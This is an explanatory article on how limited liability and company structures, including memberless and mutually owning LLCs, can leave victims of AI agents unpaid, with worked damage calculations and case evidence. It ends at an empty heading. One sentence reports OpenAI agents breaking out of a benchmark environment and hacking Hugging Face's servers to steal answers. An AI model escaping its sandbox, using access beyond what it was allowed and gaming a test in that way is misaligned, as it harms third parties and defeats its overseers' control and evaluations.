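# Judgment-proof AI companies and the avoidance of liability through corporate structure

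## What limited liability protects, and whom it leaves unpaid

A person or company is judgment-proof when it can pay little or none of the damages a court might award. An injured party can win in court and still collect almost nothing. Courts have seen this problem with taxi fleets, oil shipping and hazardous waste. It arises again with AI agents (software that carries out a task through its own sequence of actions), because an agent can do a great deal of harm while the company that runs it owns very little. The people who build or profit from such a system might use a company of this kind to protect their own money from claims.

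The calculations from here on use a hypothetical company with $5 million in assets, whose AI agent causes $100 million of harm to people who never dealt with it. A court awards the victims the full amount. If the company hands over everything it has, they receive five cents for each dollar they lost, and $95 million remains unpaid. Under company law's default rule, nobody else has to pay it.

### Two pools of assets

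The law treats a company, like a human being, as a legal person, which means it can hold rights and duties, own property, sue and be sued. When founders register a company, whatever it buys in its own name belongs to it and not to them. In *The Essential Role of Organizational Law*, Hansmann and Kraakman (2000) call this asset partitioning. The company's assets and its owners' assets form separate pools, and each set of creditors has its own pool to claim against.

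The partition works in two directions. Suppose one investor owns all of the example company and has another $200 million in the bank. The company's creditors, including the victims of its agent, cannot collect from the $200 million. This is limited liability, the rule that a company's owners do not owe its debts merely because they own it. Hansmann and Kraakman call it defensive partitioning. Now suppose the investor goes bankrupt over an unrelated property deal. The investor's bank cannot seize the company's $5 million directly. It can take over the investor's shares, but even if it then winds the company up, the company's own creditors collect first. Hansmann and Kraakman call this affirmative partitioning, and they think it is the more important of the two.

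A firm that supplies linen to hotels can judge whether a hotel business is sound, but if the same corporation also owns oil wells, the supplier has to worry about oil too. On this theory, separate companies let each supplier watch one business. Owners could not achieve this by contract, because they would need the agreement of every one of their personal creditors. *Organizational Law as Commitment Device* (2017) credits the theory with "unrivaled supremacy among business law scholars".

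Owners could largely create limited liability for themselves by contract. Before Parliament made limited liability generally available in 1855, large English companies wrote limits on their members' liability into their contracts, and a court upheld such clauses in 1852. But a contract binds only its parties, and a company cannot agree terms with a stranger whom its software will injure next year. Hansmann and Kraakman stress that owners are protected against accident victims' claims only because organizational law provides that protection. A legislature can therefore reconsider that protection without changing companies' agreements with their lenders.

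### The case for the rule, and where it weakens

*Limited Liability and the Corporation* (Easterbrook and Fischel, 1985) gives the standard defense of limited liability. A person who buys $100 of stock can lose only $100. Investors can therefore spread their money over many firms, whereas under unlimited liability each extra holding would put their whole fortune at risk again. Shareholders can watch managers less closely and need not care how rich other shareholders are. Shares trade at one price whoever buys them, which makes it easier to take over a badly run firm. Managers can back a risky product with a good expected return, because its failure will not ruin anyone who holds the stock.

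Somebody still bears the loss when a firm fails. For lenders, suppliers and employees, Easterbrook and Fischel have a good reply, which is that these people chose to deal with the company and could set their terms to reflect the risk. They can charge more, ask for payment in advance, or insist that the owner guarantee the debt personally, as lenders to small companies commonly do.

An involuntary creditor has none of these options. This is someone who never chose to deal with a company but is owed money because the company injured them. If the example company's agent empties a stranger's bank account, that stranger will have had no chance to ask for a guarantee or even to find out what the company owned. Hansmann and Kraakman call limited liability in tort (the law of civil wrongs such as negligence) "a doctrine of very dubious efficiency". It gives a business a reason to choose its legal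 form to push accident costs onto other people, and less reason to spend money on precautions.

The distinction between voluntary and involuntary creditors can be unclear. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026) treats AI legal services as a classic judgment-proof case, because early-stage companies with limited funds often provide them. The likely victims are customers, whom Easterbrook and Fischel would count as voluntary creditors. But someone who consults a chatbot because they lack a lawyer is badly placed to price the risk that the provider cannot pay, or to sue it afterwards.

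The victims may not even get the full $5 million. *Toward Unlimited Shareholder Liability for Corporate Torts* (Hansmann and Kraakman, 1991) points out that in US bankruptcy, tort claimants come behind secured creditors, who are lenders with a claim on particular property, and share what is left with the general creditors. If a bank has lent the example company $4 million against its assets, the bank takes $4 million and the victims divide at most $1 million, or a cent for each dollar of harm. An owner who finances the business with secured loans, including the owner's own loans, therefore leaves less for victims than one who puts in the same sum as equity.

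Easterbrook and Fischel concede that losses to involuntary creditors are a real drawback of limited liability, but they think insurance reduces it. Managers cannot spread their careers over many firms as investors spread their money, so they want the company insured against claims that would destroy it, and the insurer charges for the risk. Easterbrook and Fischel also recognize that insurers exclude very large losses and may refuse risks that would hit many policyholders at once. The motive to insure is weaker in a subsidiary, whose managers often hold posts in the parent and keep them if the subsidiary fails. A parent could give a risky activity to a subsidiary with minimal capital, keep the profits if things went well, and start another subsidiary if they did not.

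Victims fare worse when this reasoning is applied to AI. A company managed by software has no human manager with a career to lose, so it has even less reason to insure. If it has a single owner, limited liability also brings few of its usual benefits for share trading and monitoring among shareholders. Easterbrook and Fischel nevertheless warn against making parent companies liable for every subsidiary. A taxi group liable for all its cabs would face higher costs than an independent firm with one cab, and the independents tend to carry less insurance.

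Scholars disagree about how often victims go unpaid. Schley calls limited liability "a phantom problem" and asks where all the uncompensated tort victims are. Hansmann and Kraakman cite work by Ringleb and Wiggins, who found that small firms formed unusually fast in hazardous US industries between 1967 and 1980 and concluded that many of them existed mainly to avoid liability. How fast firms form is only indirect evidence of why they form. But Schley's argument is also limited, because uncompensated victims can be hard to find. When a hazard acts slowly, owners can dissolve the company before anyone sues, and a victim who sees no point in suing a company without assets leaves little trace in the records.

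Some scholars doubt that efficiency explains limited liability. Millon's *Piercing the Corporate Veil, Financial Responsibility, and the Limits of Limited Liability* describes it as a subsidy to business investment at the expense of creditors, most clearly tort victims. Verstein, a law professor at UCLA, points out that states compete for incorporation fees and so gain from widening limited liability even where victims bear the cost. From 1849 to 1931, California instead applied pro rata liability to all corporations, which made each shareholder responsible for unpaid debts in proportion to their holding. Hansmann and Kraakman would bring that rule back for torts. A person with 5 percent of the example company would then owe $4.75 million of the unpaid $95 million.

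### Who else could pay

An AI system usually involves several parties, and limited liability concerns only some of them. The developer builds the model or system. The deployer uses it in a business or service, as the example company does. A user, who may be the deployer's customer, gives it instructions. The operating company's owner may be a person or a parent corporation, and an insurer may have agreed to cover part of the loss.

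One firm can fill more than one of these roles. Pearson's *Capitalizing Untethered AI Agents* recounts how OpenAI's agents, while working on a cybersecurity benchmark in July 2026, broke out of their test environment and hacked into the servers of the AI company Hugging Face to steal the answers. OpenAI was both developer and user, so Hugging Face had an obvious party to sue. If a small company with no money had been running the agents, Hugging Face would have needed a legal basis for holding someone else liable.

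A limited liability company, or LLC, is a US business form whose owners are called members. Under the Delaware Code's *Liability to third parties* (2023), an LLC's debts are its own, and no member or manager owes them "solely by reason of being a member or acting as a manager". A member or manager could still be liable on other grounds. The D.C. Code's *Liability of members and managers* and the North Carolina General Statutes' *Liability of members, managers, and other company officials to third parties* (2013) contain the same qualification.

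The word "solely" limits the protection to debts that people would owe only as owners (or, in these statutes, as managers). They remain liable for their own wrongs. An investor who put $5 million into the example company and read its quarterly reports owes the victims nothing more. But anyone who personally switched off the agent's spending limits after an engineer's warning may owe damages for that act, whether or not they own shares. The rule does not protect a developer or user with no stake in the company. Claims against them depend on what they did or promised, and a claim on the insurer depends on the policy.

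When several parties share the fault, the amount victims recover can depend on the size of each share. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), an experiment with mock jurors, includes a rule under which a defendant with at least 51 percent of the fault may have to pay the whole award if the other defendant has no money. A defendant with less than 51 percent owes only its own share. Suppose a solvent developer bears 40 percent of the fault for the $100 million and the example company bears 60 percent. The victims collect $40 million from the developer and $5 million from the company, leaving $55 million unpaid. If the developer's share were 51 percent, it could owe all $100 million.

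Most victims will therefore look to the developer for payment, though a large enough disaster could exhaust a developer's assets too. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) considers an unexpected liability of $20 billion, two hundred times the award in the example. It finds that companies in the S&P 100, an index of large US firms, are very implausible candidates for being unable to pay, but that many AI startups could quite plausibly be unable to. Whether OpenAI and Anthropic could pay depended largely on whether they could raise new capital in time, so an assessment from 2025 may not hold for long.

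### Three structures

People who worry about judgment-proof AI companies have three different arrangements in mind, and each leaves the victims with a different difficulty.

The most ordinary case is a thinly capitalized company with an owner. The company holds far less money than the harm its business could foreseeably cause, but its owner may be rich and easy to trace. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) propose a version for AI agents, the "A-corp", which has human owners and limited liability. They stress that the owners can still lose their whole stake and that existing doctrines can make them liable beyond it. In the example, the stake is only $5 million, so recovering the other $95 million depends on those doctrines. They include claims for the owner's own wrongs and veil piercing, in which a court disregards the company's separateness and makes its owner pay its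 debts.

A company might have no human owner. One candidate in the United States is the memberless LLC, which its founders arrange to continue without members while software determines its actions through the operating agreement. Andres Knobel of the Tax Justice Network, in *AI, human accountability and company ownership* (2025), fears that AI agents could form hundreds of companies, all with limited liability and none with a human director or owner to pursue. Such a company has no owner for limited liability to shield, so victims have no owner's assets to claim beyond the company's own and have to look to whoever built, set up or used the agent.

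Argentina's government sent Congress a bill for AI-run companies in May 2026. The Next Web's *Argentina's AI-run companies plan still can't do without humans* (2026) reports that human shareholders would be optional, but even the most autonomous format would need a human legal representative and a human promoter with unlimited liability for the company's obligations at formation. If the promoter's liability ends there, it will do little for someone the company injures years later. The bill had not become law by September, when Pessarini (2026), in *Milei y su plan de crear un "laboratorio de impunidad artificial"*, reported experts' warnings that it would make the country a "laboratory of artificial impunity". President Javier Milei had already argued in the Presidencia de la Nación's *Legal personhood for AI companies* (2026) that if an AI cheated him, he would rather have a net worth to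 claim against than no protection at all. He is right that legal personality tells a victim which assets to pursue, but it does not add to those assets, so a company with $5 million can still pay no more than $5 million.

In the remaining arrangement, the AI is itself a legal person. It would own property and appear in court in its own name, whether or not a company was also involved. According to the Casualty Actuarial Society's *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents*, no jurisdiction treats AI agents this way, and the law attributes their actions to their owners. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) warns that personhood could leave injured people "pursuing empty remedies against assetless AI defendants" while those who profit from the system escape liability, though it accepts that compulsory insurance or human oversight might prevent this. In all three arrangements, the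 defendant may be unable to pay. Personhood adds the danger that a developer or deployer who could pay has a new defense, that the AI committed the wrong and it did not.

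## How to measure the harm an underfunded AI company leaves unpaid

After an accident, the example company's victims collect five cents for each dollar they lost. The company also has little reason to prevent accidents, because it will never pay for most of the harm they cause. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell 1986) works out how much this weakens the incentive to take care, and writers on AI liability still start from its model.

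### What the company leaves out of its calculations

A company with assets A may run a business that could cause a larger harm, H. It can lower the probability of an accident, p, by taking care, for instance by testing its agent for longer or having a person approve large payments. The best level of care for society minimizes the cost of care plus the expected harm, p × H. But the company can lose no more than A. If it is liable for every accident it causes, it will minimize the cost of care plus p × A and ignore whatever it would owe above A. Shavell gives the example of an electric utility that might build a nuclear plant, despite the risk of billions of dollars of damage, because it has only $100 million in assets to lose.

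Suppose the example company's agent has a 2 percent chance of causing the $100 million harm in a given year. The expected harm is then $2 million a year, of which the company expects to pay $100,000 (2 percent of its $5 million). The other $1.9 million, or p × (H − A), is the expected unpaid harm. This figure can be used to compare companies before anything has gone wrong.

An underfunded company may also run a business that does more harm than good. If its agent earns $1 million a year before accident costs but imposes $2 million of expected harm, the owner will still go ahead, because their own expected loss is only $100,000.

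The company also has little reason to insure. A fair premium for full cover would be $2 million a year, of which $1.9 million would cover losses that victims would otherwise bear. Shavell shows that a risk-neutral company (one that cares only about its average result) never buys liability insurance if its assets are smaller than the harm. A risk-averse owner buys none below a certain level of assets. Above that level, the owner buys full cover if the insurer can observe how careful the business is, and partial cover otherwise. Easterbrook and Fischel hoped that managers would insure to keep their companies alive, but on Shavell's analysis that motive is weakest in companies with the fewest assets.

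### When it pays to be careful

Now suppose the company can buy a precaution for $400,000 a year that cuts the chance of the accident from 2 percent to 1 percent. The precaution reduces expected harm to society by 1 percent of $100 million, or $1 million, so it is well worth its price. Whether the company buys it depends on the company's assets and the liability rule.

Under strict liability, the company pays for the harm its agent causes whether or not anyone was at fault. The precaution reduces the company's expected payment by 1 percent of its $5 million in assets, or $50,000, so a company that cares only about money would not spend $400,000 on it. The precaution saves the company more than it costs only if the company has more than $40 million in assets, because 1 percent of $40 million is $400,000.

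Under negligence, the company pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. If a court would regard this precaution as reasonable care, a careless company has a 2 percent chance of losing everything it owns, while a careful one owes nothing even if the accident happens. The precaution therefore saves the company an expected 2 percent of its assets, which is more than the precaution costs if those assets exceed $20 million. The threshold is lower than under strict liability because a careful company no longer pays for the accidents that care fails to prevent. The example company would save only $100,000, so it will skip the precaution under negligence as well.

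The table gives the results for a risk-neutral company without insurance, in millions of dollars a year.

| Company's assets | Strict liability: takes care? | Expected harm | Left unpaid | Negligence: takes care? | Expected harm | Left unpaid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 million | No | 2.0 | 1.9 | No | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| $30 million | No | 2.0 | 1.4 | Yes | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| $50 million | Yes | 1.0 | 0.5 | Yes | 1.0 | 1.0 |
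| $100 million | Yes | 1.0 | 0 | Yes | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The best liability rule for victims depends on the company's assets. At $5 million, the choice between negligence and strict liability makes no difference. At $30 million, the company is careful only under negligence, and negligence leaves less harm unpaid even though victims collect nothing under it from a careful company. At $50 million, the company is careful under both rules, so strict liability is better for victims.

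These thresholds assume that victims can always prove their case, which is optimistic for AI agents. The Casualty Actuarial Society describes incidents in which an agent deleted a user's inbox or escalated a dispute with an insurer, and it was difficult to reconstruct what the agent did and why. If victims could prove their case only half the time, both thresholds would double, to $80 million under strict liability and $40 million under negligence. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (Bauer, 2026) models a related difficulty in expert services. If the same underlying AI model produces and checks a piece of work, the checker may share the producer's errors, and the chance of proving a mistake falls.

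Shavell also treats care as effort that does not use up the company's money. *On the Judgment Proof Problem* finds that strict liability can produce more care than negligence if the company must pay for care in cash. Cash spent on safety is partly money the company would have lost to victims anyway, so limited assets act as a discount on care. In the example, the discount lowers the strict-liability threshold only slightly, from $40 million to $39.6 million, and leaves the negligence threshold at $20 million. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* explains that the discount matters less the rarer the accident.

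The size of the possible accident matters much more. A 40 percent chance of a $5 million harm and a 2 percent chance of a $100 million harm both come to $2 million a year, but the example company could pay for all of the first harm and only 5 percent of the second. A 1-in-50,000 chance of a $100 billion harm also comes to $2 million a year, of which the company would be expected to pay $100. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) reports signs that AI risk is moving in this direction, as incidents seem to be getting rarer per unit of use while the worst loss a single incident could cause is growing.

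### Evidence from hazardous industries

The best evidence on whether companies use corporate structure to avoid liability comes from pollution and industrial disease. Ringleb and Wiggins (1990), in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards*, studied dangers that take years to make people ill. The delay gives a firm time to protect itself, for example by moving the dangerous stage of production to a separate small company. Ringleb and Wiggins tested for this with regressions on the formation of small firms, which Hansmann and Kraakman cite. They linked faster entry in risky sectors to changes in liability rules in the early 1970s.

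A count of new firms does not show how many victims went unpaid, and firms also hand work to smaller companies for ordinary reasons such as cost. *Accidents Waiting to Happen* studied accidental pollution using differences in strict liability laws between US states and over time. Strict liability reduced the frequency and severity of releases. Small firms, partly sheltered from liability, may have specialized in riskier processes, though their number did not necessarily grow. If so, liability law may move dangerous work into existing small firms, which a count of new companies would miss.

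*The Limits of Limited Liability* (Akey and Appel, 2020) has a cleaner test, because a court changed the rule for some companies and not for others. Before 1998, US appeals courts disagreed about when a parent company had to pay to clean up a toxic site after its subsidiary ran out of money. In some regions, the parent had to pay if it controlled the subsidiary or could have controlled it. The Supreme Court's Bestfoods decision ended those broader rules. Akey and Appel compared plants in the regions where parents gained protection with plants in regions that already had the narrower rule. Their data cover 6,953 parent companies from 1994 to 2003, with an average of 2.8 plants each.

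In the five years after the decision, plants whose parents had gained protection released 5 to 9 percent more toxic waste into the ground than the comparison plants. They also cut back by 15 to 17 percent on production changes that would have reduced waste. Output and employment did not detectably change, so the extra pollution seems to have come from less care rather than more activity. Plants without a parent company showed no increase. The effect was concentrated in the less solvent subsidiaries, as Shavell's model predicts. The share of subsidiaries with a high-risk credit score also rose by about one percentage point, from an average of 4.3 percent.

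The study measures pounds of waste rather than injuries or unpaid claims. It relies on emissions that plants report themselves, and nearly 85 percent of the observations record no ground pollution. Separate rules on waste disposal remained in force at working plants, which may have limited the increase. The decision affected parents that already had subsidiaries, so the study provides little evidence of how many people would set up a company to escape liability. The results suggest a moderate loss of care among established firms, most of which were regulated.

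A later ruling, the 2008 Apex Oil decision, worked in the opposite direction. It made it harder for companies to shed certain cleanup duties in bankruptcy, which exposed their lenders to the cost and gave them a reason to press for cleaner operations. *Environmental Liabilities, Creditors, and Corporate Pollution* (2022) finds that pollution fell at the affected firms, as one would expect if companies had polluted more when they could leave the cleanup bill unpaid.

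Akey and Appel list cleanup claims by the US Environmental Protection Agency of $4.8 billion against Lyondell Chemical, $3.6 billion against Asarco and $2.1 billion against Chemtura. All three companies filed for bankruptcy, and the agency recovered only a fraction of its claims. These cases partly answer Schley's question about where the uncompensated victims are, although the creditor was a government agency rather than an injured person. They also show that large companies can be judgment-proof.

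### What different AI businesses could pay

Evidence of this kind is still missing for AI companies. Researchers can find out roughly what some of them own, and there are records of incidents, but the claim that an AI company with less to lose tests its agents less is inferred from evidence on landfills and chemical plants. The inference is stronger when the likely victims are strangers, because they have no business to withdraw from the company. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* points out that a company whose product hurts its own customers may lose their business, which gives it a reason to be careful even if it could never pay a court award.

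A one-person company running agents is the closest real equivalent to the example company, and it may own much less than $5 million. OpenClaw, a free program released in early 2026, lets anyone run an agent that reads email, deploys code and executes commands on their computer. According to the Casualty Actuarial Society, a review of the marketplace for OpenClaw add-ons found 341 malicious ones, which had compromised more than 9,000 installations. An agent running a stranger's code can attack the same banks and networks whether its owner is a student or a corporation. The owner may well be personally liable for setting up the agent carelessly, but victims will recover little if the owner's savings are as small as the company's. The recorded harms from such agents have mostly been minor so far, and a $100 million loss from one remains hypothetical.

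A start-up that builds its product on another company's model usually has more money, but it can also repeat the same harm across many users. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* notes that a small legal-services company can serve thousands of users at little cost, so one systematic error reaches all of them. If the error costs 20,000 users $5,000 each, the harm is $100 million. Many of these providers limit their liability in their terms of service, and ordinary insurance may not cover the remaining losses. *Three Ceilings* (2026), which formally models solvency as one limit on what an expert provider can credibly promise to pay, reports that several large US insurers have filed to exclude AI from their policies.

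The company that licensed the AI model to the start-up may be far richer. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) analyzes a formal model of a provider and the firms that build on its system, and finds that making the provider liable has mixed effects. Liability gives the provider a direct reason to invest in safety, but it also makes the whole business less profitable and leaves everyone with less to invest. In some cases the provider recovers the cost through higher fees, and neither safety investment nor anyone's profit changes.

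Some developers publish their models' weights, the numerical values that training produces, for anyone to download. The publisher cannot recall them, and the harm they might do is unrelated to the publisher's income. Pearson asks who should answer for a model that somebody else has retrained or merged with another one. Publishers also differ widely in wealth. According to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, in mid-2025 the French developer Mistral had revenue of about $30 million a year and a valuation of about $6 billion, while Meta, which has also published weights, had net assets in the hundreds of billions. A victim would have to prove that the publisher was responsible, which would be the main obstacle in a claim against Meta. After proving it against a small publisher, the victim might still find very little to collect.

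### A trillion-dollar company can still be judgment-proof

The largest developers could pay for almost any ordinary accident. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* doubts whether Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, could pay a $20 billion liability, which is about the most that commercial insurers would cover for a single firm. Those doubts date from mid-2025, when the company was worth around $60 billion, and are now out of date. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, an analysis of the prospectus for the company's share sale, Mowshowitz (2026) puts Anthropic's funds on hand at about $131 billion. The company went public in November 2026, valued at more than $1 trillion.

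A large enough catastrophe would still exceed the company's means. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) draws a comparison with COVID-19, which by one estimate cost the United States $16 trillion, and notes that someone might use AI to spread a worse virus. $131 billion would cover less than 1 percent of that cost. The share sale has since brought in more, but even double the amount would cover under 2 percent. EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026) reports that the company warned investors in its prospectus that a catastrophic incident could cause losses beyond insurers' capacity or expertise.

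Victims would also have to share the $131 billion with Anthropic's other creditors. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion. Suppliers' claims in a bankruptcy would be smaller than that, because the payments fall due over years and suppliers could resell much of the capacity. Suppose a disaster caused $500 billion of harm. Victims would collect about 26 cents on the dollar if Anthropic owed nothing else, and about 19 cents if suppliers had claims of $200 billion with the same priority.

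The company's market value does not help victims much. It is the value of shares that belong to shareholders, whom limited liability protects. Anthropic can turn its high valuation into cash only by selling new shares, which it would have to do after the disaster, when customers had left and regulators might have shut down the product. New investors would also know that their money was going to the victims. Borrowing would be difficult for the same reasons. Much of an AI developer's value lies in its algorithms, reputation and staff. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* notes that such assets are often hard to sell when a firm defaults, and that California does not let employers stop staff from leaving for a competitor.

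Market value does affect the incentive to be careful. Shavell's model counts only the assets a company has now, but the owners of a trillion-dollar company would lose a trillion dollars of shares if it collapsed, even though victims would receive little of that money. The amount that deters such a company is therefore much larger than the amount it can pay. For a one-person company with no prospects, both amounts are close to zero. Partly for this reason, *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, whose author works for an AI insurance company, concludes that limited assets are not the main problem at the largest developers. It argues that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI probably wouldn't behave very differently if their companies had to hold $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash. It gives more weight to the race for market share and founders' overconfidence.

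This is a fair criticism of applying Shavell's model mechanically to rich companies, but catastrophes remain a problem. A developer's shares can only fall to zero, so its owners would lose the same amount from a $2 trillion harm as from a $16 trillion one. Weil argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that most of the expected harm from AI lies in disasters too large for anyone to compensate. If so, ordinary damages do little to discourage most of the expected harm, however rich the developer is.

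Kovač (2020), in *Judgement-Proof Robots and Artificial Intelligence*, reached a similar view before AI agents were in common use. He argues that even strict liability may not produce enough precaution, because a system that learns from its own experience will behave in ways nobody foresaw, and he wants regulators to act before harm occurs. His argument combines two problems that need different solutions. Even a rich company may fail to prevent an accident it could not foresee, and a poor one may also ignore a danger it understands. Only the second problem comes from a lack of assets. As long as the law attributes an agent's actions to the people behind it, the relevant assets are those people's rather than the robot's.

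*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) puts the case for acting early into a formal model. Two developers race to deploy artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with the full range of human mental abilities. A catastrophe would hurt both of them whichever one deployed first, so the fear of it does not make either more willing to wait. Damages due after the catastrophe do not help if nobody is left to collect them. The model therefore has each developer put up money in advance and lose it if it deploys without an independent safety certificate. Deploying first is then worthwhile only if the value of the technology exceeds

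(I + (1 − π) × D) / (π × (1 − 2S)),

where I is the cost of deployment, π the probability that the system is safe, D the money at stake and S the share of the value that goes to the developer who comes second.

In an invented example, the cost is $10 billion, the chance of safety is 90 percent and the second developer's share is 20 percent. With no money at stake, racing ahead is profitable once the technology is worth about $18.5 billion. With $100 billion at stake, that threshold doubles to about $37 billion. But a developer can lose only what it was able to put up. If that is $20 billion, the threshold is about $22 billion, not much higher than with no penalty.

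## How a company with no human owner is set up, and whether it holds

Every company in the calculations so far had an owner who could lose the money invested in it. But the founder of an AI company could also withdraw and leave the software in charge, so that nobody owns the company. *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC* (Bayern, 2014) explained how to do this with an ordinary US limited liability company. Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, had useful automated businesses in mind, such as networks of vending machines, but the same arrangement would leave an injured person with no owner to sue.

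A founder who gives up ownership can still receive income from the company. In *Algorithmic Entities* (2018), LoPucki, a law professor at UCLA, points out that a founder could program the software to pay its spare cash to the founder or to anyone the founder chose. The founder could also license the software to the company for a fee, or lend the company money secured on its assets. LoPucki uses the term "algorithmic entity" for a legal entity controlled entirely by software, and he expects some founders to create one to limit their liability for what the software does.

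### Setting up a memberless LLC

*Are Autonomous Entities Possible?* (Bayern, 2019) sets out the procedure in four steps. The founder of the example company would first register an LLC and become its only member. The LLC would then adopt an operating agreement, the private contract that governs it, under which it will take "actions as determined by an autonomous system". Next, the founder would transfer the software, the hardware and the $5 million to the LLC. Finally, the founder would withdraw, leaving an LLC with no members that acts on the program's outputs.

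If the technique works, it is because an agreement can refer to almost anything people can check. A lease, for example, can tie the rent to a price index. Bayern (2016) argues in *The Implications of Modern Business-Entity Law for the Regulation of Autonomous Systems* that an enforceable agreement can likewise give legal effect to whatever state an algorithm is in. If the program orders server time, the operating agreement makes that order the company's decision. The program doesn't have to be intelligent, so no court has to decide whether it is.

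Victims can sue the LLC like any other debtor, regulators can fine it, and the state can dissolve it. If the software cannot hire a lawyer to answer a lawsuit, the victims may win by default. Collecting the money could be harder. Software can hold cryptocurrency without a bank, in which case a court might have to break into the system and seize the private keys, the secret codes that control the funds.

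Bayern writes that a designer's liability for negligently releasing a dangerous system "probably stands" even if an LLC owns the system, and he never suggests that a founder could escape liability by leaving the company.

### When the last member leaves

The founder's withdrawal is the doubtful step, because LLC statutes have rules for a company that loses its last member. Many states have adopted a version of the Revised Uniform Limited Liability Company Act, a model law. Under its 2006 text, an LLC dissolves after "the passage of 90 consecutive days during which the company has no members". The 90 days allow for ordinary gaps in ownership, such as the few weeks that children may need to settle who will take over a family company after their surviving parent dies.

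The uniform act also lists the rules that an operating agreement cannot change, and Bayern noticed that the 90-day limit is not on the list. The drafters' comment on the 2013 revision supports him. According to that comment, the grounds for dissolution are default rules, which an agreement can change, except where a court or the state orders the dissolution. In a state with this wording, a founder could write an agreement under which the company never dissolves for lack of members.

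New York's LLC statute is less helpful to Bayern's argument. The text on Justia, a legal website, dissolves an LLC "at any time there are no members", unless the last member's legal representative agrees in writing to continue the company and bring in a new member. The representative has 180 days to do this, "or such other period as is provided for in the operating agreement". In *Company Law and Autonomous Systems*, Bayern, Burri and colleagues read that last phrase as permission to stay memberless for as long as the agreement allows.

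That reading is a stretch. The period in the statute is the time allowed for finding a new member. Even if the founder sets it at 500 years, a judge could still conclude that the company dissolved on the day the founder left if no one intended to find a new member. Delaware's provision has the same structure, with 90 days in place of 180. The Delaware Code also provides that an LLC agreement is not "unenforceable by reason of there being only 1 person who is a party". Because this doesn't cover an agreement with no parties, a challenger could question whether the agreement still binds the company once the founder has gone.

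Bayern needs only one state to accept the technique, and he thinks Virginia's statute is the clearest. It mentions an LLC "that has no members as of the commencement of its existence", and by his account it sets no default deadline for replacing a member who leaves. Provisions like this exist for shelf companies, which lawyers register in advance and keep until a client wants one. They show that a company can legally exist without members, but it is much less clear that Virginia's legislature expected one to do business for decades.

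If a court decides that the example company did dissolve, the company enters a period of winding up, in which it sells its assets and pays its debts, and can still sue and be sued. Bayern notes that winding up can take years and that people who are not members can carry it out. The $5 million therefore remains available to victims. But under the 2013 uniform act, members keep their protection from the company's debts after it dissolves, so the founder does not become liable for the other $95 million merely because the memberless arrangement failed.

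### Two companies that own each other

A founder can avoid the rules on memberless companies by making two LLCs each other's only member. The founder creates LLCs A and B, each with an operating agreement that requires it to follow the software's decisions. A then admits B as a member, B admits A, and the founder withdraws from both. Because each LLC always has a member, the 90-day period never starts.

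This works only if a company can be a member of an LLC. The uniform act defines a member as a "person", and its definition of a person includes a "limited liability company" as well as an individual. Delaware's LLC statute also counts artificial entities as persons. Corporations face an extra obstacle because, under Delaware's corporation law, a corporation's shares that are held by a company it controls "shall neither be entitled to vote nor be counted for quorum purposes". LLC statutes typically have no such rule, and the paired companies do not need to vote because their agreements leave every decision to the software.

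The paired structure is the stronger of Bayern's techniques. LoPucki doubts that New York's law or the uniform act allows a memberless LLC, but he accepts that the pair would work under both. Matthew Scherer, a lawyer and Bayern's most persistent critic, wrote that he saw no provision that would obviously prevent it. For victims, the pair is no better than a memberless LLC. B formally owns A but may hold nothing except its interest in A, and a court that pierced the veil between them would find no human owner of either company.

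A founder could also keep human members but make them powerless. Bayern imagines an LLC with 1,000 members, chosen largely at random and each paid a small sum to join. Changing anything requires 990 of them to agree, and 20 have promised to vote no. More simply, four people who all want the software to run the company could agree that only a unanimous vote can overrule it. These companies have human owners whom a claimant could name, but the owners have limited liability like any others and probably never did anything a court could fault them for.

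### Would a court refuse to recognize it?

In *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues* (2019), Scherer argues that courts would not let an LLC continue without members. New York defines an LLC as "an unincorporated organization of one or more persons", so on his reading a company with no members is no longer an LLC. He also argues from the fact that the uniform act divides LLCs into member-managed and manager-managed ones, which seems to leave no place for software.

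Bayern's reply to these textual points is convincing. New York's definition applies "unless the context otherwise requires", and the same statute clearly allows for a company with no members for at least 180 days. The uniform act defines a member-managed LLC as any LLC that is not manager-managed, so every LLC is one or the other, whoever runs it. Scherer also argued in a blog post that New York's references to a manager as "him or her" implied a human, but companies have managed other companies in New York for decades.

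Scherer objects more broadly that the result is absurd, and that judges avoid reading a statute in a way the legislature could never have wanted. Bayern answers with a hypothetical in which a robot's LLC buys a house for $350,000 that is worth $390,000 eight months later, when the neighbors discover who the owner is and go to court. He asks what claim they could bring, and who would get the house if the judge declared the LLC dissolved. By the time anyone challenges such a company, it may have made thousands of contracts that a court would be reluctant to undo. Bayern also points out that lawyers once regarded the one-person company as a loophole.

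Nobody in the story has been hurt, so it doesn't cover the hard case. If the example company's agent stole someone's savings, the victim would plainly have a claim, and a judge would have a reason to look hard at an arrangement that left the victim unpaid. But the victim might not want the court to declare the company invalid, because the company's $5 million is the only money certain to be available. Challenging the structure would help only if the court then treated the founder as the true owner or held the founder liable for releasing the agent.

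No court is known to have decided whether an AI company can exist without members, and nobody has publicly confirmed that one is in business. The lack of public confirmation is weak evidence that none exists, because operating agreements are private and, as Bayern remarks, a founder could name a false member.

LoPucki came closest to testing such a setup. Delaware law puts a board of directors in charge of a corporation unless its certificate of incorporation says otherwise. He registered BA 230 Corporation with a certificate that gave it no board and made an LLC its manager, and the Secretary of State accepted the filing. LoPucki concluded that no human needs to take part in managing a Delaware corporation. Other scholars support his reading of the statute, but the Secretary of State's acceptance does not settle what a judge would do after an accident.

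### Germany, Switzerland and the United Kingdom

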